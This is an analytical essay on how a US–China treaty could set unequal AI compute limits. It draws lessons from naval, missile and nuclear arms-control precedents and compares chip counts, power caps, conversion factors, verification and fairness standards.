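Katō also expected the limits to shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States could afford to outbuild Japan, so a fleet 60% the size of a capped American fleet might be better for Japan than one that kept falling further behind an uncapped one.

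The signatories made the count easy to check by defining how to measure a ship's weight and naming every capital ship each navy could keep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the treaty's list of ships to be scrapped. Owners had six months to disable most of those ships and 18 months to finish scrapping them. The treaty also limited the quality of new capital ships, which could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

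Even so, one exception could lead to changes in the other countries' fleets. Japan insisted on keeping a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, so the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones.

### Why Japan left

The limits on capital ships held for more than a decade, but the competition moved to other types of ship. The U.S. Navy notes that in 1922 countries had used most of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. Each country could also convert two existing hulls into large carriers. There was no overall cap on cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and every signatory built them. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in these classes overall, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers.

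Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to show how opposition to arms limitation grew. The Navy Ministry supported limits, but many officers did not, particularly on the Naval General Staff, and the two sides clashed violently over the London treaty. According to *Return to great power competition*, the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the Japanese attack on Manchuria in 1931, and from mid-1933 it published large numbers of pamphlets to regain control. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, writes that the navy asked for a drastic revision of the limits in 1934. Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the Washington treaty that December and left at the end of 1936.

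Japan resented the ratio, but resentment alone cannot explain why the bargain failed. Oh (2025) asks why Japan accepted a lower limit and then kept to it. Japan stayed in the treaty through the 1920s and early 1930s, even though the Western powers had rejected its proposal on racial equality in 1919 and the United States barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. The timing better fits Asada's account, in which the bargain failed when the officials who valued it lost their influence over naval policy.

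The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, draws a different lesson from the same history in *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The paper argues that the other navies spent years designing fleets around limits that Japan then abandoned, so the treaty rewarded the country most willing to leave. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale. The paper blames both failures on weak verification and the small penalty for defecting, and says that AI has both problems and "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It therefore recommends that Washington talk to Beijing but not sign an agreement.

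The biological case supports this argument much better than the naval one. Battleships take years to build in large shipyards, and Japan left the treaty openly with two years' notice, so the other parties had time to respond. In 1936 the US Navy was weaker than it might have been, but Congress had declined to build it up even to the treaty's limits. Without a treaty, Japan might well have passed 60% of American battleship strength sooner.

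The claim about tonnage is only partly right. R Street is referring to the number of parameters in a model, which is a poor measure of capability. Training FLOP and rated chip speed are closer equivalents to tonnage, because inspectors can define them and, with access, estimate them. Tonnage was an imperfect measure too, since the negotiators of 1922 couldn't tell from it that carriers would matter more than battleships by 1941.

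### Launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement that allowed the technically weaker side more launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which long-range missiles are fired. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers held by the United States and the Soviet Union. The agreement's text and the State Department's letter submitting it to the president (1972) give these figures.

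| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | About 2,358 |
| Highest permitted number of submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |

Either side could add submarine launchers only by retiring an equal number of older launchers, so each side's total stayed roughly the same. The Soviet total was about 1.4 times the American total.

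*SALT II*, a history by the US defence secretary's historical office, attributes the difference to American technology. The agreement did not limit missile accuracy, warhead numbers or long-range bombers, and the United States led in all three. It was also fitting missiles with MIRVs, warheads that separate in flight and strike different targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), briefing notes from the month of the signing, points out that MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on American land-based missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new launchers. The United States had no plans to build more launchers anyway, so it gave up little by freezing their number.

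The Soviet government thought the larger number was still too small. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that the submarine limits only partly compensated for American submarine bases abroad and for the submarines of American allies. The American delegation rejected this twice. The two sides also failed to agree on a definition of a "heavy" missile, so the United States attached its own. They never agreed on how many American warheads were worth one Soviet launcher, so each government could tell its critics that it had accepted the numbers for its own reasons.

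This is the nearest precedent for giving Chinese developers more chips because each one does less. A missile with three warheads counted the same as a missile with one, just as a Rubin counts the same as an Ascend 950DT under a plain chip limit. The agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise. According to the OSD Historical Office, critics later said that SALT made the arms race worse by capping launchers but not MIRVs. In their view, this encouraged each side to put more destructive power into each missile, which made a first strike more tempting.

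Warheads were also hard to see from above, like the chips inside a data centre. A later agreement, SALT II, therefore counted every missile of a given type as having MIRVs once a country had tested that type with them.

### The demand for equal totals

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, objected that the Soviet advantage under SALT would outlast the American one. An editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes him as saying that "you cannot freeze technology" and that technology "cannot substitute for numbers". The Soviet Union could develop MIRVs of its own and would still have the extra launchers.

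Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental forces "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), calls it a "motherhood and apple pie" measure, hard for any senator to oppose. He also shows that Jackson kept changing what equality meant. In August Jackson asked for equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles, then for equal launchers with an allowance for throw weight, the payload a missile can carry. In September he added bombers. These changes left him free to find fault with almost any treaty.

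His technical point was sound. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* record a four-to-one Soviet lead in the throw weight of land-based missiles, and SALT I had not directly limited throw weight. Once Soviet engineers had MIRVs and better guidance, they could put many accurate warheads on those large missiles. According to the OSD Historical Office, officials came to fear that the extra Soviet missiles, accepted to offset a technical lag, would become an advantage when the lag closed.

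Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first tried to offset one inequality with another, letting the Soviet Union keep its lead in launchers while giving the United States a higher limit on missiles with MIRVs. In the White House's *Press Conference of Henry A. Kissinger* (1974), held at Vladivostok after President Gerald Ford met Leonid Brezhnev, he explained why this had failed. Calculating how many extra warheads would offset a given number of launchers led to "very great complexity". A short agreement would also have lapsed in 1979, just as both sides were ready to deploy new weapons, and inequalities that were bearable for five years would be much harder to accept for ten.

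Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal totals for ten years, with each country allowed 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. Kissinger credited part of this success to the move from complex proposals to simpler ones. The equal totals still left large differences, because the two countries could have different numbers of warheads, the Soviet Union kept its lead in throw weight, and American aircraft based in Europe did not count. The totals became the basis of SALT II in 1979, which Jackson also opposed. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

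### Unequal cuts to zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 avoided the problem of comparing unlike weapons by banning all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Many of the Soviet missiles also carried three warheads, while the American ones carried one each.

Moscow had reasons to accept this. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet territory within minutes, but the Soviet missiles they were traded for could not reach the United States. Both countries also ended at zero, an equal limit that is easy to defend in public. Negotiators didn't have to decide how many Pershings equalled one Soviet SS-20, because the ratio doesn't matter when both sides have none. For the same reason, a very low limit on AI training makes disputes over chip efficiency less important.

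Inspectors still had to tell permitted missiles from banned ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Inspectors would have no comparably simple way to measure whether a chip is training a model or serving customers.

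The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build such missiles in large numbers.

### Centrifuges and separative work

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal comes closest to a limit on machines of unequal efficiency. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the slightly lighter uranium-235, and thousands of centrifuges in sequence gradually raise its share.

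Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). For a quantity of product P, made from feed F with waste W left over:

separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The lowercase letters are the shares of uranium-235 in each, and the masses are in kilograms. Making 28 kg of 90% uranium, roughly the amount inspectors usually count as enough for one bomb, takes about 5,400 SWU if the feed is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. The total doesn't depend on the machine, much as a training run takes the same FLOP on any chip.

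Centrifuges vary a great deal in how much enrichment they do. Iran's first model, the IR-1, does a little under 1 SWU a year. Public estimates for the newer IR-6 are mostly between 5 and 10. The table assumes 0.9 for the IR-1 and 6 for the IR-6.

| | IR-1 | IR-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of 5,060 machines in a year | 4,550 SWU | 30,400 SWU |
| Time to make one bomb's worth | 14 months | 2 months |
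| Machines needed for 4,550 SWU a year | 5,060 | 760 |

The IR-6 centrifuge is nearly seven times as productive as the IR-1, so a limit of 5,060 centrifuges, regardless of type, would have been almost useless. Nvidia's Rubin has a similar advantage over Huawei's 950DT, with 7.3 times the BF16 performance.

The negotiators instead limited both the number and model of centrifuges. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s. Before the deal, it had about 19,000 of all types installed. Iran had to put roughly 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m model into storage. It could test small numbers of advanced centrifuges but could not keep the uranium they enriched. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the production of rotors, the hardest part to make. American officials estimated that these rules, together with a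 cap on stored uranium, lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

The cap on stored uranium was essential because a country with a large stock of reactor fuel, enriched to about 4%, has already done about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Finished models are a rough equivalent in AI, since a developer can improve one with far less computation than it takes to train a new one.

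The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, bringing the stored IR-2m centrifuges back into use and installing IR-6s. The United Nations reimposed its own sanctions in September 2025. Counting centrifuges had worked, but the sanctions relief Iran received in return depended on each new American president, and the stored machines made it easy for Iran to reverse its side of the deal.

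Iran's centrifuge limits differ from a limit on chips in two important ways. The United States accepted no limit on its own centrifuges, so Iran's limits did not set a ratio between rivals. A centrifuge also does only one kind of work, so one figure describes it well, whereas the ranking of two chips can change with the number format.

### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains the most unequal of the five limits. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members may not have nuclear weapons. They must also open their nuclear material to IAEA inspection, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian sites to offer.

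In exchange, the treaty gives all members a right to civilian nuclear technology. The five also promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The promise has no deadline and no penalty for breaking it. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five states still have nuclear weapons and none plans to give them up soon.

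Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have complained about its unequal rules for decades. India, which never joined, called the system "nuclear apartheid". China denounced the treaty as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992, as one of the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers. In 2017, more than 120 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members.

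Yet the NPT has lasted far longer than the other unequal agreements. Almost every country belongs to it, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. The most likely reason it has lasted is that most members did not want nuclear weapons, or cared more about their neighbours not having them. China is in a different position on AI because it already has a large AI industry and wants a larger one.

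### When unequal numbers held

Unequal limits lasted while the side with the worse terms was getting something it valued in return, and they became fragile when that benefit was due to end before the inequality did. Japan was protected from new American bases for as long as it was bound to its inferior ratio, which helps explain why the treaty survived the 1920s. The American lead in warheads, by contrast, was bound to shrink. Iran lost its sanctions relief after about two years, although its limits were meant to last for ten or more.

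Limits on quality helped as well. The Washington naval treaty capped the size and guns of each battleship, and the Iran deal named the permitted centrifuge model. SALT I had few such limits, and its negotiators relied on a five-year term instead. A battleship under the Washington treaty was supposed to serve for 20 years, but a single new Ascend can halve Nvidia's lead per chip within months, so a five-year term would be far too long for chips.

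Having few parties and a clear count also helped. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre find that simple rules usually work best, but that the United States and the Soviet Union managed complicated ones because only two governments had to agree and the limits applied to production in peacetime. A chip agreement between the United States and China would have the same advantages, though it would need help from Taiwan, South Korea and other countries that make chips or chipmaking machines.

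Technical justifications for unequal limits were weakest in domestic politics. A senator or an admiral could explain 1,710 against 2,358, or five against three, in one sentence, but what compensated for the lower limit took much longer to explain and was often partly secret. In both cases, domestic opponents used the unequal numbers to demand equality. The US Senate asked for equal levels within four months of the signing of SALT I, and by 1934 Japan was calling for a common upper limit for the largest navies.

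### Where chips differ

Warships and missiles have few civilian uses, but most AI chips serve ordinary customers. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the inspections that prove compliance also reveal military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their work to AI. Agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily distinguish forbidden technology from permitted technology and when the forbidden technology is separate from the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. According to the paper, a treaty limited to superintelligence has better prospects, because the benefits would be so large that governments might accept losing some secrets.

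Errors in the exchange rate may also do more harm under a compute limit than under a nuclear one. At Vladivostok, Kissinger said that any ceiling under discussion would allow enough weapons to destroy humanity several times over, so its exact level mattered less than its existence. A side with 20% fewer warheads than it deserved could still retaliate, but a side with 20% less computing power than it agreed to has more to fear if a lead in AI can become decisive. Whether such a lead is possible is disputed.

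Countries could also break a compute limit faster than a naval one. A navy needed about three years to build a battleship, and its rivals could watch, but a cluster that legally runs existing models can exceed a low training limit within days. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months. On Gan's assumptions, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. These dates depend on invented values for costs and benefits, but the mechanism is plausible, and it had no close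 equivalent in a freeze on missile launchers.

In Gan's model, the leader also has a reason to resist equality that Jackson never had to consider. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An unequal chip limit that gave China the same computing power as the United States would be fairer to China, but it would leave Washington less time to respond if China broke the agreement.

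## Ways to write an unequal limit and how each can fail

An unequal limit that gave both countries the same computing power would have to allow China more hardware. With 2025 systems, an American developer needs 15,400 B200s drawing 31 MW to finish the reference job in 100 days, while a Chinese developer needs 49,500 Ascend 910Cs drawing 72 MW. Negotiators could write those numbers into a treaty or aim for a similar result by other means. The table applies five designs to one large cluster in each country.

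| Design | What the treaty fixes | Reference job in 100 days | What inspectors must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national numbers | Two chip counts, or two power limits | 15,400 and 49,500 chips, or 31 and 72 MW | Chips or megawatts, and the type of chip |
| One limit with conversion factors | A number of points, and the points each chip model uses | 49,500 points each, if a 910C uses one | How many of each model a cluster holds |
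| Cap on total performance | Combined rated speed | 38,600 PFLOP/s each | The same, plus each model's rated speed |
| Agreed ratio | China's computing power as a share of America's | At 10 to 1, China would need 1,000 days | Every chip in both countries |
| Equal FLOP limit with unequal alarms | Training FLOP, and the cluster sizes that prompt a visit | 10^26 FLOP each; alarms at the national numbers above | Training records, with counts and meters as a warning |

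### Separate national numbers

A separate chip limit for each country is the easiest design to explain. At first it works well for China, because its developers can train as much as American ones despite having weaker chips. But the limits suit only the hardware that negotiators had in mind, and both countries will buy new chips. The table keeps the limits at 15,400 and 49,500 chips and varies the type of chip used.

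| Chips in use | American cluster, BF16 | Chinese cluster, BF16 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 and Ascend 910C | 38,500 PFLOP/s | 38,600 PFLOP/s | None |
| Rubin and Ascend 950DT | 61,600 PFLOP/s | 27,200 PFLOP/s | United States, 2.3 to 1 |
| Rubin and Ascend 970 | 61,600 PFLOP/s | 108,900 PFLOP/s | China, 1.8 to 1 |

The last row assumes that Huawei doubles the 950DT's BF16 speed twice by late 2028, as its roadmap implies. It also assumes that American operators are still using Rubins then, although Nvidia should have something faster. Even so, the same treaty could favour the United States in 2026 and China in 2028 without either country breaking it.

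### Conversion factors and caps on performance

Negotiators could instead give both countries the same limit and weight each chip by its performance. Suppose a 910C counts as one point and a cluster may hold 49,500 points. By BF16 speed, a B200 counts as 3.2 points, a Rubin as 5.1 and a 950DT as 0.7. Either country could fill its cluster with 15,400 B200s, 9,600 Rubins or 70,000 950DTs. An operator with a full cluster has to remove about three 910Cs to install a B200, so an upgrade saves space and electricity but adds no computation.

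A cap on total performance, such as a limit in H100-equivalents, gets the same result by adding up rated speeds, without a negotiated list of factors. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals with caps of this kind, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s. The reference job needs 3.86 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is between the two. Either country would need 386 days for the job under the lower cap and 39 days under the higher one. Reaching the lower cap takes 4,000 B200s or 12,800 Ascend 910Cs.

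Negotiated factors can correct for differences that rated speed doesn't capture. If Ascend clusters do about 15% less useful work than their ratings imply, a 910C could count as 0.85 points instead of one, and China could install 58,200 of them. But each correction adds another number for the two countries to argue over.

Both versions, like a limit on training FLOP, still allow gains from better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that even a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations it catalogued.

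### An agreed ratio

A ratio limit ties one country's computing power to the other's. The existing versions are American export policies meant to preserve an American lead. In an August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed holding China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips, to 10% of the American total. In December, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that each country's total matters more than how single systems such as CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack compare.

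If negotiators applied that ratio to single clusters, an American cluster the size of the reference job would entitle China to a 3,860 PFLOP/s cluster, or about 4,950 Ascend 910Cs. If they applied it to national totals, China could still put all its chips into one project. The United States could also keep expanding, and whenever its capacity doubled, China's allowance would double too. The treaty would still need an absolute cap to limit dangerous projects.

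China also has little reason to sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. A ratio that moved towards parity over time might overcome that objection, but the United States would have to agree to give up its lead on a schedule.

This design is the hardest to verify because inspectors need complete totals for both countries. The US government estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascends in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000 (Phillips-Robins and Tan 2026, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). The disputed 600,000 chips could run 12 reference jobs at once. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the low figure came from internal government assessments, while the higher estimates included dies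 that Huawei had obtained illicitly from TSMC.

Moolenaar would rely on a yearly assessment by US intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that these agencies are poorly equipped for this kind of commercial intelligence, and that one wrong estimate would distort a year of licensing decisions. The effects would outlast that year because chips stay in service for years. For example, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the 2023 controls.

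### Equal FLOP limits with unequal alarms

The two countries could also accept the same limit on training FLOP and use hardware thresholds only to decide which clusters to inspect. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would visit an American cluster at 15,400 chips or 31 MW and a Chinese one at 49,500 chips or 72 MW. Clusters of these sizes could reach the limit in about 100 days. A mistake in the assumed ratio of chip efficiency would then lead to a missed or unnecessary inspection. Under separate national limits, the same mistake would give one country a legal right to more computation.

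A missed inspection can still be serious, because a Chinese operator with 70 MW of GB200s would stay under the alarm and could perform 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Negotiators could prevent this by setting both alarms at 31 MW, but inspectors would then also visit Chinese sites that could perform only 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP with CloudMatrix systems. China would have to accept more inspections, but its training limit would stay the same. The looser alarm mainly spares Chinese operators some inspections, and the United States could reasonably ask for good records in exchange.

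Alarms don't help with clusters that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government actively conceals a site, others cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The reference job needs about 39,000, which is within that range.

### Refilling the allowance with better chips

The most serious weakness of separate national numbers is that China could keep its larger allowance after it no longer needed it. A B200 does the work of 3.2 Ascend 910Cs, and a megawatt of GB200 systems does the work of 2.3 MW of CloudMatrix. If f is the share of the allowance that an operator refills with this hardware, then:

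- computing power under the chip allowance = original × (1 + 2.2f)
- computing power under the power allowance = original × (1 + 1.3f)

Refilling a tenth of the allowance adds 22% to the cluster's computing power under the chip limit and 13% under the power limit. Doubling the computing power takes about 22,500 B200s. The table shows a complete refill at 30% utilisation.

| Hardware in the Chinese allowance | Computing power with 49,500 chips | Reference job | Computing power with 72 MW | Reference job |
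|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.0 | 100 days | 1.0 | 100 days |
| H200 | 1.3 | 79 days | 1.5 | 65 days |
| B200 or GB200 | 3.2 | 31 days | 2.3 | 43 days |

The last row would be a breakout, although the operator had stayed within the number of chips or megawatts in the treaty.

Legal imports could supply the chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports licences approved by US officials between December 2025 and May 2026. They cover almost 18 times the 49,500-chip allowance, although the records show approvals rather than shipments. If most of the chips are of the H200's class, they could raise the cluster's computing power by only about a quarter under the chip limit. A threefold increase would require licences for Blackwell chips. Legal supply can also change within months. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US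 approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter.

Smuggling is more worrying because smuggled chips have no licence to check. Nanos and colleagues estimated that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had already reached China, and less than 5% of that would fill a 72 MW allowance. A declared Ascend cluster would be a convenient place to install smuggled chips, since it already has the building, the cooling and permission to use the power.

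Domestic progress is slower and legal. If the Ascend 970 reaches 2.2 PFLOP/s in BF16, 49,500 of these chips will have 2.8 times the computing power of the original cluster. The power allowance should loosen less, because SMIC's manufacturing process will have improved little.

Applying both allowances would help somewhat. A cluster of 49,500 B200s draws about 99 MW, so a 72 MW cap would limit the operator to roughly 35,800 B200s and the gain to 2.3 times.

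### Replacement rules, revision and expiry

The most direct remedy is to tie the extra allowance to the chip model installed. A Chinese cluster could have 49,500 chips if they were all 910Cs, but each B200 would count as 3.2 chips toward that limit. This replaces separate national limits with conversion factors, and it also requires a rule that nobody may install a new model until it has a factor.

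Inspectors then have to make sure that the chips in the racks are the declared ones. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires a technical body to approve every transfer of chips in advance and lets inspectors watch. It also bans salvaging parts from retired chips without permission. An unequal limit could build on these rules by allowing chips to be exchanged only while inspectors test the new chip and see the old one destroyed.

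Routine repairs would not overwhelm them. One American supercomputing centre recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, at which a cluster of 49,500 chips needs about 220 new ones annually. An operator secretly doubling its computing power would have to install 100 times as many. Ascends may fail more often than Nvidia's chips, but probably not often enough to hide a swap that large. Power meters could also reveal the swap, because a B200 with its share of the system draws about 38% more power than a 910C. An operator could hide the difference by running the new chips slowly, but it would lose some of the added computing power.

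Scheduled revision is the usual answer to changing technology. The draft treaty calls for a review conference every three years and acknowledges that the interval may have to be shorter. A chip ratio would almost certainly need more frequent review, since Huawei plans a fourfold increase in speed between 2026 and 2028. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body can change the limits on training and cluster size immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the change needs the consent of a council on which the United States and China each have a veto, so whichever country gained from an outdated number could block the update.

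China's extra allowance could expire automatically after 12 months unless both governments renewed it. This would give Beijing a reason to provide the data required for renewal. But Washington could refuse to renew even if Chinese chips had not improved, and China would then have to switch off 34,100 of its 49,500 chips. A gradual reduction would be less drastic. If China's total allowance fell by 10% a quarter, it would still be about 32,500 chips after a year of failed talks.

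The draft also mentions hardware locks that would disable chips unless several governments kept renewing the licences. These locks could enforce an expiry date without site visits if both countries trusted them. The draft has no expiry date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but must first hand over or disable its large clusters. An unequal limit would need a similar clause, or China could use a generous allowance to acquire hardware, then withdraw and keep it.

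### Who rates the chips

Conversion factors and performance caps both give operators a reason to want low ratings for their chips. A manufacturer could ship a chip with software that limits its speed, obtain a low factor, and remove the limit later. It could also design a chip around the rule, as Nvidia legally did when it built the H20 to comply with US export controls. According to Rhodium Group, the H20's reduced computing speed makes it poor for training large models, but its strong memory makes it ideal for running them. A July 2025 letter from national security specialists, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), objected to H20 sales partly because Nvidia had designed the chip to get around the controls.

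A limit based on measured performance, which might seem fairer than one based on rated speed, lets the operator control the measurement. Suppose negotiators accept that Ascends reach only 20% utilisation and allow China 74,200 of them. If engineers later reach 30%, the cluster can do one and a half reference jobs in 100 days. Better software alone can produce a gain of that size, as Huawei's Pangu team showed, so the engineers need not have cheated in the first test. MeriTalk reports a similar case from a January 2026 letter by Moolenaar, who wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get high performance from export-limited H800s by adapting algorithms, software and hardware to one another.

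Rated speed is therefore the safer basis. Engineers from both countries can measure it by running a chip as fast as it will go, regardless of how well its owner uses it. A fixed correction, like the 0.85 points above, could account for the shortfall in real training.

A chip's usefulness depends on more than its speed. Moolenaar's August letter proposes four measures for export rules: total processing performance, performance density (computing power relative to chip area), the speed of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. An export rule can set a separate ceiling for each, but a conversion factor has to combine them into one number, and the choice of weights will favour one side. For example, more weight on memory would raise the 950DT's factor and reduce the number of those chips China could install.

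Neither manufacturers nor a single government could credibly set the factors. The draft treaty leaves technical definitions to its international body and sets a procedure for disputes. A government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and then the council can step in. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so a dispute between them over the Ascend 970 could go unresolved.

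It would help to count a disputed chip, by default, at the higher of the two proposed factors until a jointly run laboratory had tested samples. The owner would then want to hand over samples quickly. But the rival would be tempted to propose an absurdly high factor, so the default should lapse if the laboratory missed a deadline through no fault of the owner.

### Narrowing the gap by selling chips

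Washington could also narrow the hardware gap instead of compensating for it. Phillips-Robins and Tan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace propose chip export rules that could form part of such a bargain, although their aim is to keep American companies in the Chinese market without losing the US lead in computing power.

Their first rule would let American companies sell chips up to the quality of the latest ones widely available from Chinese manufacturers. Prototypes would not count, so a Chinese company could not loosen the rule by making a few showpiece chips. The second rule would limit sales volume so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times as much computing power as China. They estimate the current ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1. By comparison, the January 2026 export rule allows China up to half as many H200s as American customers buy, which they calculate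 could mean 2 million chips.

Sales on these terms would do little to narrow the performance gap per chip, since the imported chips would be no faster than Huawei's. But they could narrow the gap in power use, because chips made by TSMC are more energy-efficient. If the imported chips were as efficient as an H200, the reference job would need about 47 MW in China instead of 72 MW, and the power ratio would fall from 2.3 to 1.5. China could then accept a power limit closer to the American one.

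To close the per-chip gap, Washington would have to go well beyond the proposal and sell China Blackwells. It could offer 15,400 B200s for every 49,500 Ascend 910Cs that inspectors saw destroyed. China's computing power would stay the same, its electricity use would fall by more than half, and the same limit on the number of chips would suit both countries.

The volume rule has the same measurement problem as any ratio. Suppose China has 1 million H100-equivalents and the target is 8.5 to 1. If the true ratio today is 9 to 1, the United States can sell about 59,000 H100-equivalents, enough for one reference job at a time. If it is 12 to 1, the United States can sell about 412,000, enough for ten. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that estimates will be wrong and advise officials to decide which error they would rather make. Moolenaar prefers caution and would stop sales whenever the ratio fell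 below 10 to 1.

Rhodium Group had already objected to this kind of sliding scale in July 2025. If Washington allows exports of better chips each time Huawei's chips improve, Beijing has an extra reason to support Huawei. Rhodium Group also doubts that China wants to depend on American chips. Chinese energy-efficiency rules technically barred the H20, and Beijing could use similar rules against other imports. James argued in August 2026 that the H200 had arrived too late, when domestic chips already dominated the market.

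These objections are stronger against a policy meant to keep China dependent than against a deal that gives China chips in exchange for accepting a limit. If the limit counts each chip by its performance, progress at Huawei doesn't give China a larger allowance. Dependence remains a problem, though, because Washington could stop deliveries after China had destroyed its Ascends. Beijing would probably want each batch of new chips installed before it gave up the old ones, which would briefly put the cluster over its limit.

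Rhodium Group's point about quantity is harder to answer, because large numbers of modest chips can run models across a whole economy even if they are poor at training. Matching quality alone therefore does not limit what China can do with them. The volume cap is meant to address this, but one government's licensing office would run it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, had pressured staff to speed up approvals. If the sales were part of a treaty, inspectors could compare American shipping records with China's chip register and detect excess chips before operators installed them.

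## Whether an unequal limit could be accepted as legitimate

Negotiators could write a limit that lets American and Chinese developers do the same amount of training, but they would still have to get both governments to sign it and to keep to it after the first awkward revision. The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states often obey unenforceable rules because they regard them as legitimate. Whether Washington and Beijing would regard a compute limit as legitimate depends partly on what they think it should make equal.

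### Four standards of fairness

Suppose an agreement allows the largest American cluster 15,400 B200s, enough to finish the reference job in 100 days. The table shows how many Ascend 910Cs the largest Chinese cluster could have under four standards. As before, the American cluster is assumed to hold 1,000,000 H100-equivalents now, and the Chinese cluster 70,000.

| Standard | What it makes equal | 910Cs allowed | Time for the reference job |
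|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | Chips per cluster | 15,400 | 321 days |
| Same computation | Rated speed per cluster | 49,500 | 100 days |
| Same sacrifice | Percentage of the cluster given up | 3,500 | 3.9 years |
| Same security | Protection against the other side | 4,950 on one American view, at least 49,500 on a likely Chinese one | 1,000 days, or 100 at most |

Setting the same limit on chips or megawatts for both countries favours the United States. If both are instead allowed the same amount of computation, neither has an advantage in training, although Chinese developers still pay about twice as much for the hardware. A FLOP limit, a cap on performance and a set of conversion factors are all meant to equalise computation.

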